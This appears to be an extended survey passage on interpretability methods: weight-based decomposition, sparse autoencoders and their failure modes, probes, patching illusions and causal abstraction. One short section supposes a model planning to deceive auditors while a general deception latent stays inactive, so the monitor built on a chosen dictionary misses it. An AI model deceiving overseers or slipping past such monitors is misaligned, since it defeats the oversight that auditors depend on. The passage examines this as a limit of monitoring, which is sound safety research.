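The number of components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number allowed varied from half to four times the original. The transcoders trained for comparison used more latents whenever their dictionaries were larger. This is good evidence that the method doesn't keep dividing mechanisms into finer pieces. However, two runs on the same model found components that matched only partly, so a stable number of components doesn't mean that they are the same ones each time.

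The components were about as easy to interpret as the latents of ordinary transcoders. In some decompositions, however, a rank-one component seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when *v·x* was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. Cammarata's neurons with two poles have the same ambiguity, and the penalty on frequently important components is partly meant to remove it.

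Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model closes a bracket. Given "< u , v", it predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing two components from the layer 2 and layer 3 MLPs reduced this to 0.046, and other closing symbols became more likely than ">". A circuit of just 14 components was enough to predict ">" when the researchers removed everything else, but it failed completely when they restored the supposedly unnecessary components in the most damaging way.

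The whole decomposition has a milder version of this weakness. After a 20-step search for harmful combinations, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's original and changed output distributions was 0.83, where zero means they are identical. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40.2. A thorough search can exploit tiny amounts of interference that would never matter in practice, so complete resistance isn't necessarily the right goal. But Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance is enough for explanations of single inputs to combine into an explanation of the whole model.

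They also edited the model by hand. One component was important at the start of emoticons such as ":)", and they changed its write direction so that the model would predict "o" instead, making a surprised face. The edit worked, but finetuning on 947 examples got the same result with fewer side effects. They describe the task as cherry-picked because the model had a few components that dealt almost exclusively with emoticons.

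### Rewiring a larger model

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) made a more impressive edit in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. To save computing time, they decomposed only the mechanisms that the model uses on a chosen set of inputs and left everything else in one large component per matrix. They studied how a transformer with 12 layers and 85 million non-embedding parameters completes two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd".

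They found 248 components for these two prompts. They then exchanged the write directions within each of two pairs of components from layer 9, rescaling them but leaving the read directions alone. The edited model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", and its predictions on most other text barely changed. They say they tried the exchange on only these two pairs, so the result is unlikely to be a lucky success picked from many attempts.

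The method never trained the components to work after such an exchange, so this result is better evidence of a mechanism than good reconstruction is. Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that it is still an easy case, because each completion is a short memorised sequence. They also warn that if a network has several redundant mechanisms for a task, the decomposition may keep one and hide the others in the large leftover component.

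These models are tiny by current standards, and the full method may not work on larger ones. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied Bushnaq and colleagues' method to one matrix in each of three models. A language model had to spot which of five text examples didn't belong with a component. Guessing would score 0.20. Bushnaq and colleagues' method scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small, 0.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B, while Cao and colleagues' own method scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57. Cao and colleagues ran both methods themselves, and someone with more experience of Bushnaq and colleagues' method might have got better results from it.

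Cao and colleagues' method ties each weight component to a feature in the activations and trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output directly. It no longer requires that the components add up to the original weights, or that the model still work after every combination of removals. These requirements made weight components different from latents, and dropping them may be part of why the method scales better. Cao and colleagues regard a transcoder as a special case of their approach. If the best way to decompose weights is to start with features of the activations, the two views are less opposed than Apollo Research's argument suggests.

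### Attention across several heads

Attention is hard to split because one behaviour can involve several heads. Researchers usually study heads one at a time. With weight components, they can write a head's attention score as a sum over pairs of query and key components. Leaving out the adjustment for word position, the contribution of query component *i* and key component *j* is

(*vᵢ·x*)(*uᵢ·uⱼ*)(*vⱼ·y*)

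where *x* is the vector at the current token and *y* the vector at the earlier one. Each *u* has a separate part for each head, so the same pair can contribute to several heads at once.

In the four-layer model, one head in layer 1 attends mostly to the previous token, and a researcher would normally label it the previous-token head. Bushnaq and colleagues found one query component and one key component that together make several heads attend to recent tokens. When they subtracted this pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens disappeared in every head that had attended substantially to them. A researcher who labeled only the single head would have missed most of this mechanism.

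But the sum breaks down only the attention scores. A head turns these into attention by exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to one, so the effect of one pair of components still depends on all the others. For example, a pair that adds 2 to a token's score can raise the token's share of attention from 10% to 45%, or from 90% to 99%.

### Storing features and computing them

A list of the features in a layer doesn't show how many of them the network has computed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains a proof by Adler and Shavit (2024) that shows how far storage and computation can differ. In their setting, the inputs are on-off features, and each of the *d* outputs is on when both inputs in a chosen pair are on. The same architecture must be able to produce the outputs in any order, depending on its weights.

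The proof counts the information that the weights must hold. Specifying one ordering of a million outputs takes about 18.5 million bits. At eight bits per weight, that is 2.3 million weights, or one square layer about 1,500 neurons wide. For *d* outputs, with a fixed number of layers and a fixed precision, the width must grow at least as fast as √(*d* log *d*). A network of width *m* can therefore compute only about *m*²/log *m* outputs. A layer of that width can store far more features than this, because storing *d* sparse features needs a width that grows only with log *d*.

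The bound applies to an architecture that can handle every order, and a single task may need far fewer neurons. Hänni and colleagues, for example, designed a network that makes the AND of every pair of inputs readable, although no neuron computes any particular AND. Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and fires when at least two of them are on. To read one pair, a later layer averages the neurons connected to both members, and the accidental firings caused by other inputs mostly average out. The simplest version of the guarantee contains a factor of about 25 billion for a million inputs, so it proves that neurons can be shared this way but does not give a realistic width.

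These results give the weights view limited support. They show that the number of weights is a better guide than the number of dimensions to how much a network can compute, but they don't show that trained networks compute in superposition, or that rank-one components would reveal it if they did.

The dispute over the network with 50 neurons and 100 features concerns this. Braun and colleagues introduced that network in the same paper as parameter decomposition. Its training target contained accidental mixing because the features' directions overlapped slightly and a connection carried the input past the neurons. When Bhagat and colleagues increased the mixing from zero, the network's advantage rose and then fell. Each of their curves comes from a single run, and they haven't fully explained what the network does instead.

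Vigouroux and Sharkey used this network to validate their method. A full decomposition of its input weights gives 100 components, one for each feature, and the targeted version of their method finds exactly three when the target is three features. But if Bhagat and colleagues are right, a separate component for each feature doesn't mean that the network computes a separate ReLU for each. The decomposition can correctly identify which weights the network uses for an input without showing what those weights compute.

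Better evidence of real sharing comes from the network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained without the mixing and with a fourth-power loss. When they moved one feature's activity onto the neurons that encode another, the network's largest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. The outputs were only about 81% as strong as they should have been, so the computation is approximate.

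### Training with few connections

Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty by training a network that is easier to analyze. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything the model didn't need for a simple task. The remaining circuits often contained neurons that matched natural concepts, with few connections between them.

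At a given size, models with sparser weights were easier to interpret but predicted text less well. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. The method also applies mainly to models trained for the purpose, and its results on existing dense models were preliminary.

Even in a transformer with few connections, most weights don't have simple descriptions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found that 12 to 31% of the weights in a sparse transformer have a single short description of their function. That is a much larger share than one would expect in a dense model.

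### Wiring and activity in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have a simple model in which the weights do explain the activity. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2018), in *Linking Connectivity, Dynamics, and Computations in Low-Rank Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied networks whose neurons feed back to one another through connections with a simple structured part. In the simplest case, with the random part left out, the connections among *N* neurons form a rank-one matrix, *mn*ᵀ/*N*. If *r* is the vector of the neurons' firing rates, the feedback they receive is

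*m*(*n·r*)/*N*

In a rank-one network, the connection matrix is the outer product of two vectors, *m* and *n*, so the input that neurons receive from one another always lies along *m*, whatever the neurons are doing. Once outside input stops, activity in other directions dies away, and one number is enough to describe the state of the network. With 1,000 neurons, a million connections reduce to the 2,000 numbers in *m* and *n*. A network of rank two or three can produce activity on a plane or in a three-dimensional space, including rings like those of head-direction cells.

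The algebra is the same as for a component that reads along *v* and writes along *u*, but here the experimenter builds the low rank into the network. A language model's matrices have high rank, so researchers have to find a useful way to split them.

The worm *C. elegans* shows that wiring can reveal little without other information. White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of its nervous system in 1986, but the map was not enough to predict how the worm behaves. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time with light and recorded the responses of the others. The responses differed from what the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they aren't directly connected to.

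This is only a weak objection to the weights view of artificial networks, because their signals travel only through the connections listed in their files. But in artificial networks too, which connections matter depends on the current activity, so a researcher can't rank them from the wiring alone.

### A test that could favour weights

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that nobody has tested parameter decomposition on a network whose real connections and interference are both known. Researchers could build two such networks with identical activations at one layer. The later layers would use every feature stored there in one network and only half of them in the other. A sparse autoencoder fitted to that layer's activations would give the same result for both networks. Weight components should reveal the difference, without mistaking interference for a connection. Transcoders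 fitted to the later layers might reveal it too, so the comparison would have to include them.

The next step would be to predict the effects of edits in a language model with several billion parameters. The researchers would choose a hundred behaviours at random before looking at any components, to avoid another emoticon example. They would edit each behaviour using weight components, transcoder latents and single neurons, with the same computing budget for each method, and predict how the edited model would respond to text unlike any used for fitting. Clearly more accurate predictions from weight components would be a good reason to prefer that method. If transcoders did as well, there would be little practical reason to decompose the weights, even if Apollo Research is right about what activations contain.

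## Does a network have one correct set of features?

Two runs of parameter decomposition on the same model produced components that matched only partly, and dictionaries fitted to the same activations can also differ. Better methods might remove these differences, but a network may also have no single correct list of features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a correct set of units canonical. Such a set is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that there is no alternative set, nothing necessary is missing, and no unit divides into smaller ones. Features are identifiable, by contrast, if the data and the stated assumptions determine them, up to harmless changes such as relabelling. A network could have canonical units that recordings of its activations fail to identify. A method could also return the same dictionary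 every time because its assumptions force it to, whether or not the network uses the features in that dictionary.

### What the theorems assume

Sparsity can make feature directions identifiable. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores two features, each active on 5% of inputs and independent of the other. When at least one is active, there is a 97% chance that the other is not. Nearly all the nonzero activation vectors therefore lie on two lines through the origin, and those lines are the feature directions. If instead both features are always active, with independent strengths that follow the same bell curve, the activation vectors form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. No amount of data can then reveal the original axes, even though the features are independent.

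Klindt and colleagues argue that, under suitable assumptions about how the data arise, a network trained to classify inputs recovers the variables behind the data, up to a linear transformation. They argue that sparse coding can then undo this transformation if the variables are sparse enough.

It is unclear whether sparse autoencoders recover a network's true features in practice. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a proof by Chen and colleagues (2025) that one variant recovers the features when the activations follow an assumed model. Cui and colleagues (2025) solved for the best possible autoencoders in certain settings and found that they match the true features only under strict sparsity conditions. Tang and colleagues (2026) showed that the training objectives of autoencoders and transcoders can fail to single out one solution. Like the proof, these negative results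 concern specific mathematical models, so they don't prove that every dictionary fitted to a real network is wrong.

But the assumptions may not hold in real networks. Features in text are not independent, since a passage about Paris often mentions France, and a given word always starts with the same letter. Some features may be active nearly all the time, and others may lie on curves.

Researchers can identify more when they choose the inputs than when they only have recorded activations, as is usual in dictionary learning. Liu (2026) studied sums of functions that each depend on a single weighted sum of the input. The paper proved that one can recover the directions of those weights from noisy outputs for chosen inputs, under certain conditions, even when there are more directions than dimensions. A layer of neurons feeding one output has exactly this form, so the theorem covers recovering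 the neurons' input directions.

Sparse autoencoders can fail to recover the true features even when the data are favourable. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 independent features active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. They counted a direction as found if its cosine similarity with some latent (the dot product of the two after scaling each to length one) was above 0.8. When all features were equally common, a design called BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents on every input, found 99.9% of them.

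TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information, so BatchTopK failed for some other reason. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% of the directions and the other three designs found 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have had no reason to prefer TopK or to suspect that most of the rare features were missing.

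### How a good latent goes silent

Correlated features can also make a misleading dictionary score better than the intended one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives an example from Chanin and colleagues (2025), who call the problem absorption. Let *w*₁ be the direction for "begins with S" and *w*₂ the direction for the word "short". They are perpendicular and have length one, so there is no superposition. The S feature is active whenever the "short" feature is, and both have strength 1 when active.

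Consider a dictionary with two latents and an adjustable number *δ* between 0 and 1:

S latent: *z*₁ = ReLU((*w*₁ − *δw*₂)*·h*), with direction *D*₁ = *w*₁

"short" latent: *z*₂ = ReLU(*w*₂*·h*), with direction *D*₂ = *w*₂ + *δw*₁

| Word | *h* | *z*₁ | *z*₂ | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not an S word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another S word | *w*₁ | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ |
| "short" | *w*₁ + *w*₂ | 1 − *δ* | 1 | (1 − *δ*)*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *δw*₁ = *w*₁ + *w*₂ |

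The reconstruction is perfect for every value of *δ*. But the total activity on "short" is 2 − *δ*, so a sparsity penalty on that total favours a larger *δ*. At *δ* = 1, the S latent is inactive on "short", and the other latent supplies the first-letter information. The examples that activate the S latent most strongly would still all be S words, so its label would look perfect.

The penalty on "short" falls as *δ* rises, even if the penalty multiplies each latent's activity by the length of its direction. The direction of the "short" latent gets longer, but the total penalty is (1 − *δ*) + √(1 + *δ*²), which falls from 2 at *δ* = 0 to 1.41 at *δ* = 1.

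The activations make this outcome more likely because they lie along *w*₁ and *w*₁ + *w*₂, and no input produces *w*₂ alone. The absorbed dictionary would be the better description if later layers treated "short" as a single item and never used its first letter separately. Both dictionaries fit the recorded activations exactly, so we can't tell from the recordings which description is better.

Chanin and colleagues found a real case in Gemma-2-2B where an intervention could help. A latent for words beginning with S was generally accurate but did not activate on "short", while a latent for that particular word did. Removing the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6. Removing any other latent changed the score by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the first-letter direction from the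 "short" latent beforehand. So the model was using first-letter information that the dictionary had encoded in the "short" latent instead of the one for S.

That test covered one latent in one dictionary. Across many dictionaries, the average rate of absorption reached about 35% and rose with width and sparsity. These rates come only from first-letter spelling and depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand, so the 35% figure may not apply to concepts such as deception.

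A wider dictionary can also split a feature that has no finer parts. Makelov and colleagues generated points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, so there were only two true features. At most of the penalty strengths they tried, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower sum of reconstruction error and penalty than the best dictionary of two. When a latent divides into several more specific ones in a wider dictionary, the split may therefore come from the training objective rather than from the network.

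Narrow dictionaries tend to make the opposite mistake of merging correlated features into one latent, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging. But the network may merge those features too, in which case the merged latent is correct.

### Comparing dictionaries of different widths

If larger dictionaries only added missing features to a fixed list, researchers could hope to approach the complete list by increasing dictionary size. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, all for one layer of GPT-2 small. They moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call stitching, and measured the reconstruction error.

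Leask and colleagues counted two latents as a close match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Some latents in the larger dictionary had no close match in the smaller one. For example, one responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latent in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding unmatched latents to the smaller dictionary usually reduced the error, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. When the dictionaries had 768 and 1,536 latents, adding all the unmatched ones cut the squared error by almost 10%.

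Adding latents that did have a close match usually made the reconstruction worse, because the stitched dictionary then represented the same information twice. Some of these latents resembled several in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that the larger dictionary had combined them. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower for one latent for blue squares than for separate latents for blue and square, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

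Leask and colleagues tested whether latents were atomic by fitting a second dictionary to the directions of 49,152 latents. The second dictionary represented each direction with about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents" and explained 55% of the variance. For example, the latent for Albert Einstein divided into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, words beginning with a capital E and a few others. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

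A rough calculation suggests that four meta-latents could explain only about a tenth of the variance if the directions were random, so the observed 55% reflects real shared structure. That shared structure is weaker evidence that the Einstein latent is made of parts. An indivisible Einstein feature might still lie close to the directions for scientists and Germany, because all three topics occur in similar text. The circle of months shows that word statistics can arrange directions in this way. Leask and colleagues decomposed only the directions and did not test whether later layers respond to the scientist part and the German part separately.

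The stitching result is stronger than the meta-dictionary result because it shows that small dictionaries miss information. The meta-dictionary result leaves open whether a large dictionary splits the network's units, combines them or represents them correctly.

### Comparing dictionaries from different seeds

Researchers can also keep the width fixed and change only the random seed, which sets the dictionary's starting values. Leask and colleagues did this as a check on stitching and found that 94% of latents had a close match in the other dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), however, concluded that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

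Part of the disagreement between runs may come from the training objective. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Braun and colleagues found in 2024 that dictionaries trained purely to preserve the network's final output learned different features from different random seeds, while those trained to reconstruct the layer's activations were stable. Some designs also start every run from the same values, so agreement between their runs is weak evidence for a single correct set of features.

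The 94% figure is less reassuring than it looks because 0.7 is a loose threshold for a match. Suppose the activity in some plane has no preferred axes, and two runs learn pairs of perpendicular axes that differ by 45 degrees. Each axis in one run then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with an axis in the other, so all the axes count as matched even though the runs divide the plane as differently as possible. The comparison also ignores when the latents are active. In a toy study by Bal (2026), a badly trained dictionary had latents pointing almost exactly along 22 true features, but up to 17 of these latents were inactive whenever their feature was present.

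Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), whose work the survey describes, estimated the probability that a similar latent would reappear in an independent run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. The unstable ones had weak individual effects and mostly responded to rare surface forms, but together they occupied subspaces that did reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues think different runs represent the same information along different axes. They support this with an artificial example, in which the method recovered a known subspace without finding the same latents each time. Bhalla and colleagues similarly found that dictionaries agreed weakly overall but more strongly within the space of a single concept.

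If this is right, seed instability is less damaging than it first appears, because a claim about the subspace can survive retraining even if the label on an unstable latent does not. It also suggests that some parts of a layer might have one correct set of features while others do not. The stable latents could be reasonable candidates for units, but an unstable subspace might have no uniquely correct axes, just as a map has no uniquely correct pair of perpendicular directions.

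### Dictionaries with random parts

Agreement between runs doesn't show that either dictionary is right, since both may share the same bias. Researchers therefore also use controls that shouldn't be able to find the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions of autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B. In one, the latents' directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The third froze the encoder, so each latent's activity depended on a random weighted sum and a learned threshold.

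These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12, averaged over three seeds, using the better of two random starts for each of the frozen versions:

| Version | Variance explained | Concept detection, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

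Causal editing here means changing latents so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still says people in Paris speak French. The version kept near its random start scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, close to the fully trained version's 0.90.

But the version kept near its random start is also the least random of the controls. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Random directions in this layer, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So although Korznikov and colleagues describe the permitted changes as very limited, a latent kept "near random" can point towards a real feature about thirty times more strongly than chance.

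With fully frozen directions, the causal editing score falls from 0.72 to 0.55. This control still has a trained encoder, which can learn when each latent should be active, so it is less surprising that its latents detect concepts well. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30% of latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. The controls are less informative at a later layer of the same model and in Llama-3-8B, where trained and frozen dictionaries all scored close to 0.5 on causal editing.

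Other causal tests separate learned directions from random ones more clearly. In the two-name test by Makelov and colleagues, frozen directions did much worse than trained ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) tested a dictionary of 131,072 random directions and found that steering with them had no interpretable effect on the output, even in late layers.

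### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Another control randomises the network rather than the autoencoder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted autoencoders to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared trained models with untrained ones, and with models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each autoencoder, then tested whether the descriptions predicted where the latents were active.

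In many settings, the scores for trained and randomised models were similar, especially in the larger models. The scores fell to near chance when the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, which suggests that the interpretable structure was already in the text. A random network can preserve which words are present, and a dictionary can then find a latent for each word. Heap and colleagues point out that such a dictionary may accurately describe the limited computation the random network does.

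The latents did differ in what they responded to. In randomised models, they tended to be active on only one or a few distinct tokens. In trained models, they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. The usual scores did not show this difference because a latent that responds to a single word has a description that is easy to test, such as "the word *serendipitous*".

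The contrast between trained and untrained models is much clearer in chess. When Karvonen and colleagues (2024) fitted dictionaries to a model trained on chess games, the best ones rebuilt the board with a score of 0.85, against 0.01 for an untrained model. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because its meaningful concepts are already sparse in the input. That seems right, so a good test needs properties that the network has to compute, like the position of a knight after twenty moves. It also needs to compare dictionaries with other methods. Linear probes scored 0.98 on the same chess model, so even the best dictionaries missed information that was there.

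### The case for several correct descriptions

Pluralists about decompositions think it is a mistake to search for one correct set of features. Every method assumes something about geometry. Sparse autoencoders assume that features are directions and that few are active at once, block-sparse methods assume that features are small subspaces, and parameter decomposition assumes that they are simple pieces of weight matrices. Identifiability theorems support the pluralist view, since each one depends on a prior assumption about what a feature is like.

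Two descriptions based on different assumptions can also both be accurate. Bhalla and colleagues found that most of the dictionaries they tested on years had some latents for decades and others for final digits. One can describe 1987 as a year in the eighties that ends in seven, or as a point on a curve between 1986 and 1988. The decade latents would be useful for studying how a model dates historical events, and the curve would be more useful for studying how it compares two dates.

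The best description may therefore depend on the task. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) benchmarked more than 200 dictionaries and found that increasing the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and interpretability scores for every design, but worsened absorption for all but one. Leask and colleagues found that the best width for detecting a concept with a single latent varied between datasets. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend either looking for them in other ways or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

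A pluralist can reject a dictionary that works badly for a given purpose without believing that a perfect dictionary exists. The frozen dictionaries that failed at causal control, for example, were bad for that purpose, no matter how readable their labels were.

### Why safety claims may need more

Researchers who want the network's own units reply that some safety claims can't depend on which dictionary someone chose. Suppose a company says its model is not planning to deceive anyone because the deception latent is inactive. If a wider dictionary has a separate latent for deceiving auditors, the general latent may be inactive even when the model is planning to deceive them. The company would then have mistaken a fact about its dictionary for a fact about the model. Apollo Research's distinction between features of the activations and features of the model raises the same concern.

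A pluralist could answer that the company should train a probe on examples of deception and check how often it fails. This is a strong answer for a known behaviour with good examples, and it doesn't require canonical units. It works less well for behaviour that nobody has thought of, because there are no examples to train on. Finding such behaviour was the main reason for wanting dictionaries.

To support a safety claim that something is absent from a network, a description of the network's features must be complete and must not hide the thing under another label, but it doesn't have to be unique or atomic. If two dictionaries choose different axes for the same subspace, a monitor that covers the whole subspace can work with either. A claim that a particular latent *is* the deception mechanism needs stronger support, because another dictionary might divide that mechanism between several latents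 or combine it with something harmless. The demand for one correct set of features is therefore most convincing when someone wants to remove or edit a mechanism and predict everything else that will change.

### Testing rival dictionaries against each other

Comparing two dictionaries is most useful when they reconstruct the same activations equally well but predict different results from an edit. For the word "short", one dictionary has a separate latent for the first letter S, and the other has a single latent for the whole word. Researchers could replace only the first-letter direction with the direction for another letter. If the model then misspells the word but still uses its meaning correctly, the dictionary with the separate S latent is better. If the spelling doesn't change, or the meaning is lost as well, the single latent is a better description.

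Researchers would need several hundred such disagreements, drawn at random from dictionaries with different widths, seeds and objectives, along with frozen controls. They should keep the edits close to activations the network normally produces, since its response to a very unnatural vector may reveal little about its ordinary computation. They should also set the weights of some small networks by hand, with correlated features like "short" and S, and check that the test selects the features they put in.

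If the same latents best predicted the effects of edits across tasks, and independent runs found them again, there would be a good case that at least that part of the network has a single correct set of features. If rival latents within a stable subspace predicted those effects equally well, the subspace would be a better unit than any of them. If the best latents changed with the task even after researchers had corrected for absorption and poor training, the pluralists would probably be right that no single set is correct, and researchers would have to specify which decomposition any safety claim depends on.

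## Does the network use what can be decoded from it?

Recorded activations don't show what later layers do with them, so choosing between two dictionaries that fit the same activations requires editing those activations. Probes have the same limitation. If a probe can decode from a layer's activations whether a sentence's subject is plural, a researcher might say that the layer "represents" grammatical number, which could mean any of three things.

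The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that some decoder, however complicated, predicts number better with the activations than without them. A stronger claim is that a specified kind of decoder, such as a weighted sum, can read the information to a stated accuracy. The strongest of the three is that later computation depends on the information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* grades claims about features on a similar scale, with a further level above causal use for accounts that correctly predict the effects of changes they were not fitted to.

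Finding information about a prompt in a layer is weak evidence that the network uses it. The words of the prompt already contain all the information about it that any later layer could have, so the finding shows only that earlier layers haven't discarded that information. It is more informative to find that a weighted sum can recover a property, because later layers also begin by taking weighted sums, so the property is at least available to them. But a network can ignore available information, and it can also use a feature that a probe reads badly. As the survey points out, a later layer may not need to recover a feature's value accurately to use it.

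### A probe on an idle neuron

A network with three neurons shows how a probe can succeed on activity that has no effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda used a toy network of this kind in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). The input is a number *x*, the three neurons take the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and

output = 0 × (first neuron) + 2 × (second neuron) + 1 × (third neuron)

A probe can decode *x* perfectly from the first neuron, but changing this neuron cannot affect the output. The second neuron has a strong connection to the output but is dormant, meaning it is zero for every input. Only the third neuron contributes to the output.

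Patching is supposed to expose idle neurons like the first one. Suppose the network is processing *x* = 1, and a researcher patches in activity from a run with *x* = 5.

| What the researcher patches | Resulting vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Component along (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The single-neuron patches lead to the right conclusions, but the last row is misleading. The component along (1, 1, 0) depends only on the first two neurons, and it tracks *x* because the first neuron does. Replacing it adds 2 to both neurons. Changing the first neuron still has no effect on the output, but the second neuron is now active, and its connection carries the change to the output. The patch transfers the answer completely, but through a route that the network never uses on its own.

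Makelov and colleagues argued that this can happen in real language models when researchers search for the direction whose patching has the largest effect, because the search may find a mixture of an idle direction and a dormant one. Wu and colleagues, whose own work relied on such searches, replied by showing that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the illusions in real models to the way the directions had been trained and evaluated. Their objection to the definition is reasonable, because a variable's natural direction in a distributed code runs through many neurons, and the next layer may well ignore some of them. But the reply doesn't resolve the problem shown by the toy network, so researchers still need further evidence about the route by which a successful patch worked.

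### Activations the network never produces

We could check whether the edited vector resembles any vector the network produces by itself. The vector (3, 2, 1) fails this check because the second neuron should be zero. The other two patched vectors also fail, because the first and third neurons are equal on every real input, even though one of those patches was harmless and the other gave the correct explanation.

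Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often move activations outside their natural range. They distinguish harmless departures, which don't affect later layers, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways. They also trained interventions with an extra penalty that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones. This reduces the risk of a misleading result, but doesn't guarantee that the network computed its output in the usual way. Ablation can also produce unnatural activations. Setting everything outside a plane to its average, as in the experiments on weekday circles, can easily create a vector that no sentence would produce.

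Interventions can also miss a real dependence, because later computation may restore what was removed. Wang and Reid (2026) give an example in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, using Ouro-2.6B, a language model that runs its input through the same 48 layers four times. For 42 questions that the model answered correctly, they removed the direction for the concept each question was about, only during the second pass. All 42 answers stayed correct. When they removed ten directions from the same pass, only 6 did. The later passes could apparently rebuild one missing direction from the rest of the activity, but not ten, so a researcher who removed only one might have wrongly concluded that the second pass doesn't use the concept. The loss of ten dimensions doesn't explain the errors, since removing ten directions for randomly chosen words from every pass after the first left 37 answers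 correct.

### When almost any algorithm fits

Some researchers make the more ambitious claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm, and they test it by causal abstraction. They match each variable of the algorithm to some part of the network's activity. Then they give a variable the value it has on another input, patch in the matching activity from that same input, and check whether the algorithm and the network give the same answer.

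How convincing an activation-swapping test is depends on which maps it allows between the network's activations and the proposed algorithm's variables. Suppose a network decides whether the sum of two digits is even. It might add the digits and test the total, or it might test each digit separately and compare the results. If every pair of digits produces a different activation vector, the vector identifies the pair, so a sufficiently complicated map can calculate the total from it even if the network never does. After a swap, the map can return whichever vector leads to the required output. A second map could do the same for the other algorithm, so both algorithms would pass every test.

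Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. They also demonstrated this on language models with random weights. These models cannot choose which of two names completes a sentence, but the maps fitted to them for that task passed 100% of the swap tests.

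Allowing only linear maps prevents this, but the test then assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly, which is disputed. The test might wrongly reject an algorithm whose variables lie on a curve. Nobody has a principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. Researchers can at least run the same fitting procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If it succeeds there too, the map is supplying the computation.

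### Large variance, small effect

A direction can account for most of a layer's variance and still have little effect on the output, because the effect also depends on how strongly later layers respond to that direction. Take two independent neurons. The first has a standard deviation of 10 and a connection of strength 0.01 to the output, while the second has a standard deviation of 1 and a connection of strength 1. The first accounts for 100/101, or 99%, of the layer's variance. But it contributes only (10 × 0.01)² = 0.01 to the variance of the output, compared with 1 from the second neuron, so it accounts for about 1% of the output's variance.

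Braun and colleagues found a case like this in their 2024 work on dictionaries trained to preserve a network's output. The direction with the highest variance in the activations had almost no effect on the output, but training a dictionary on squared reconstruction error would prioritize capturing that direction over any other.

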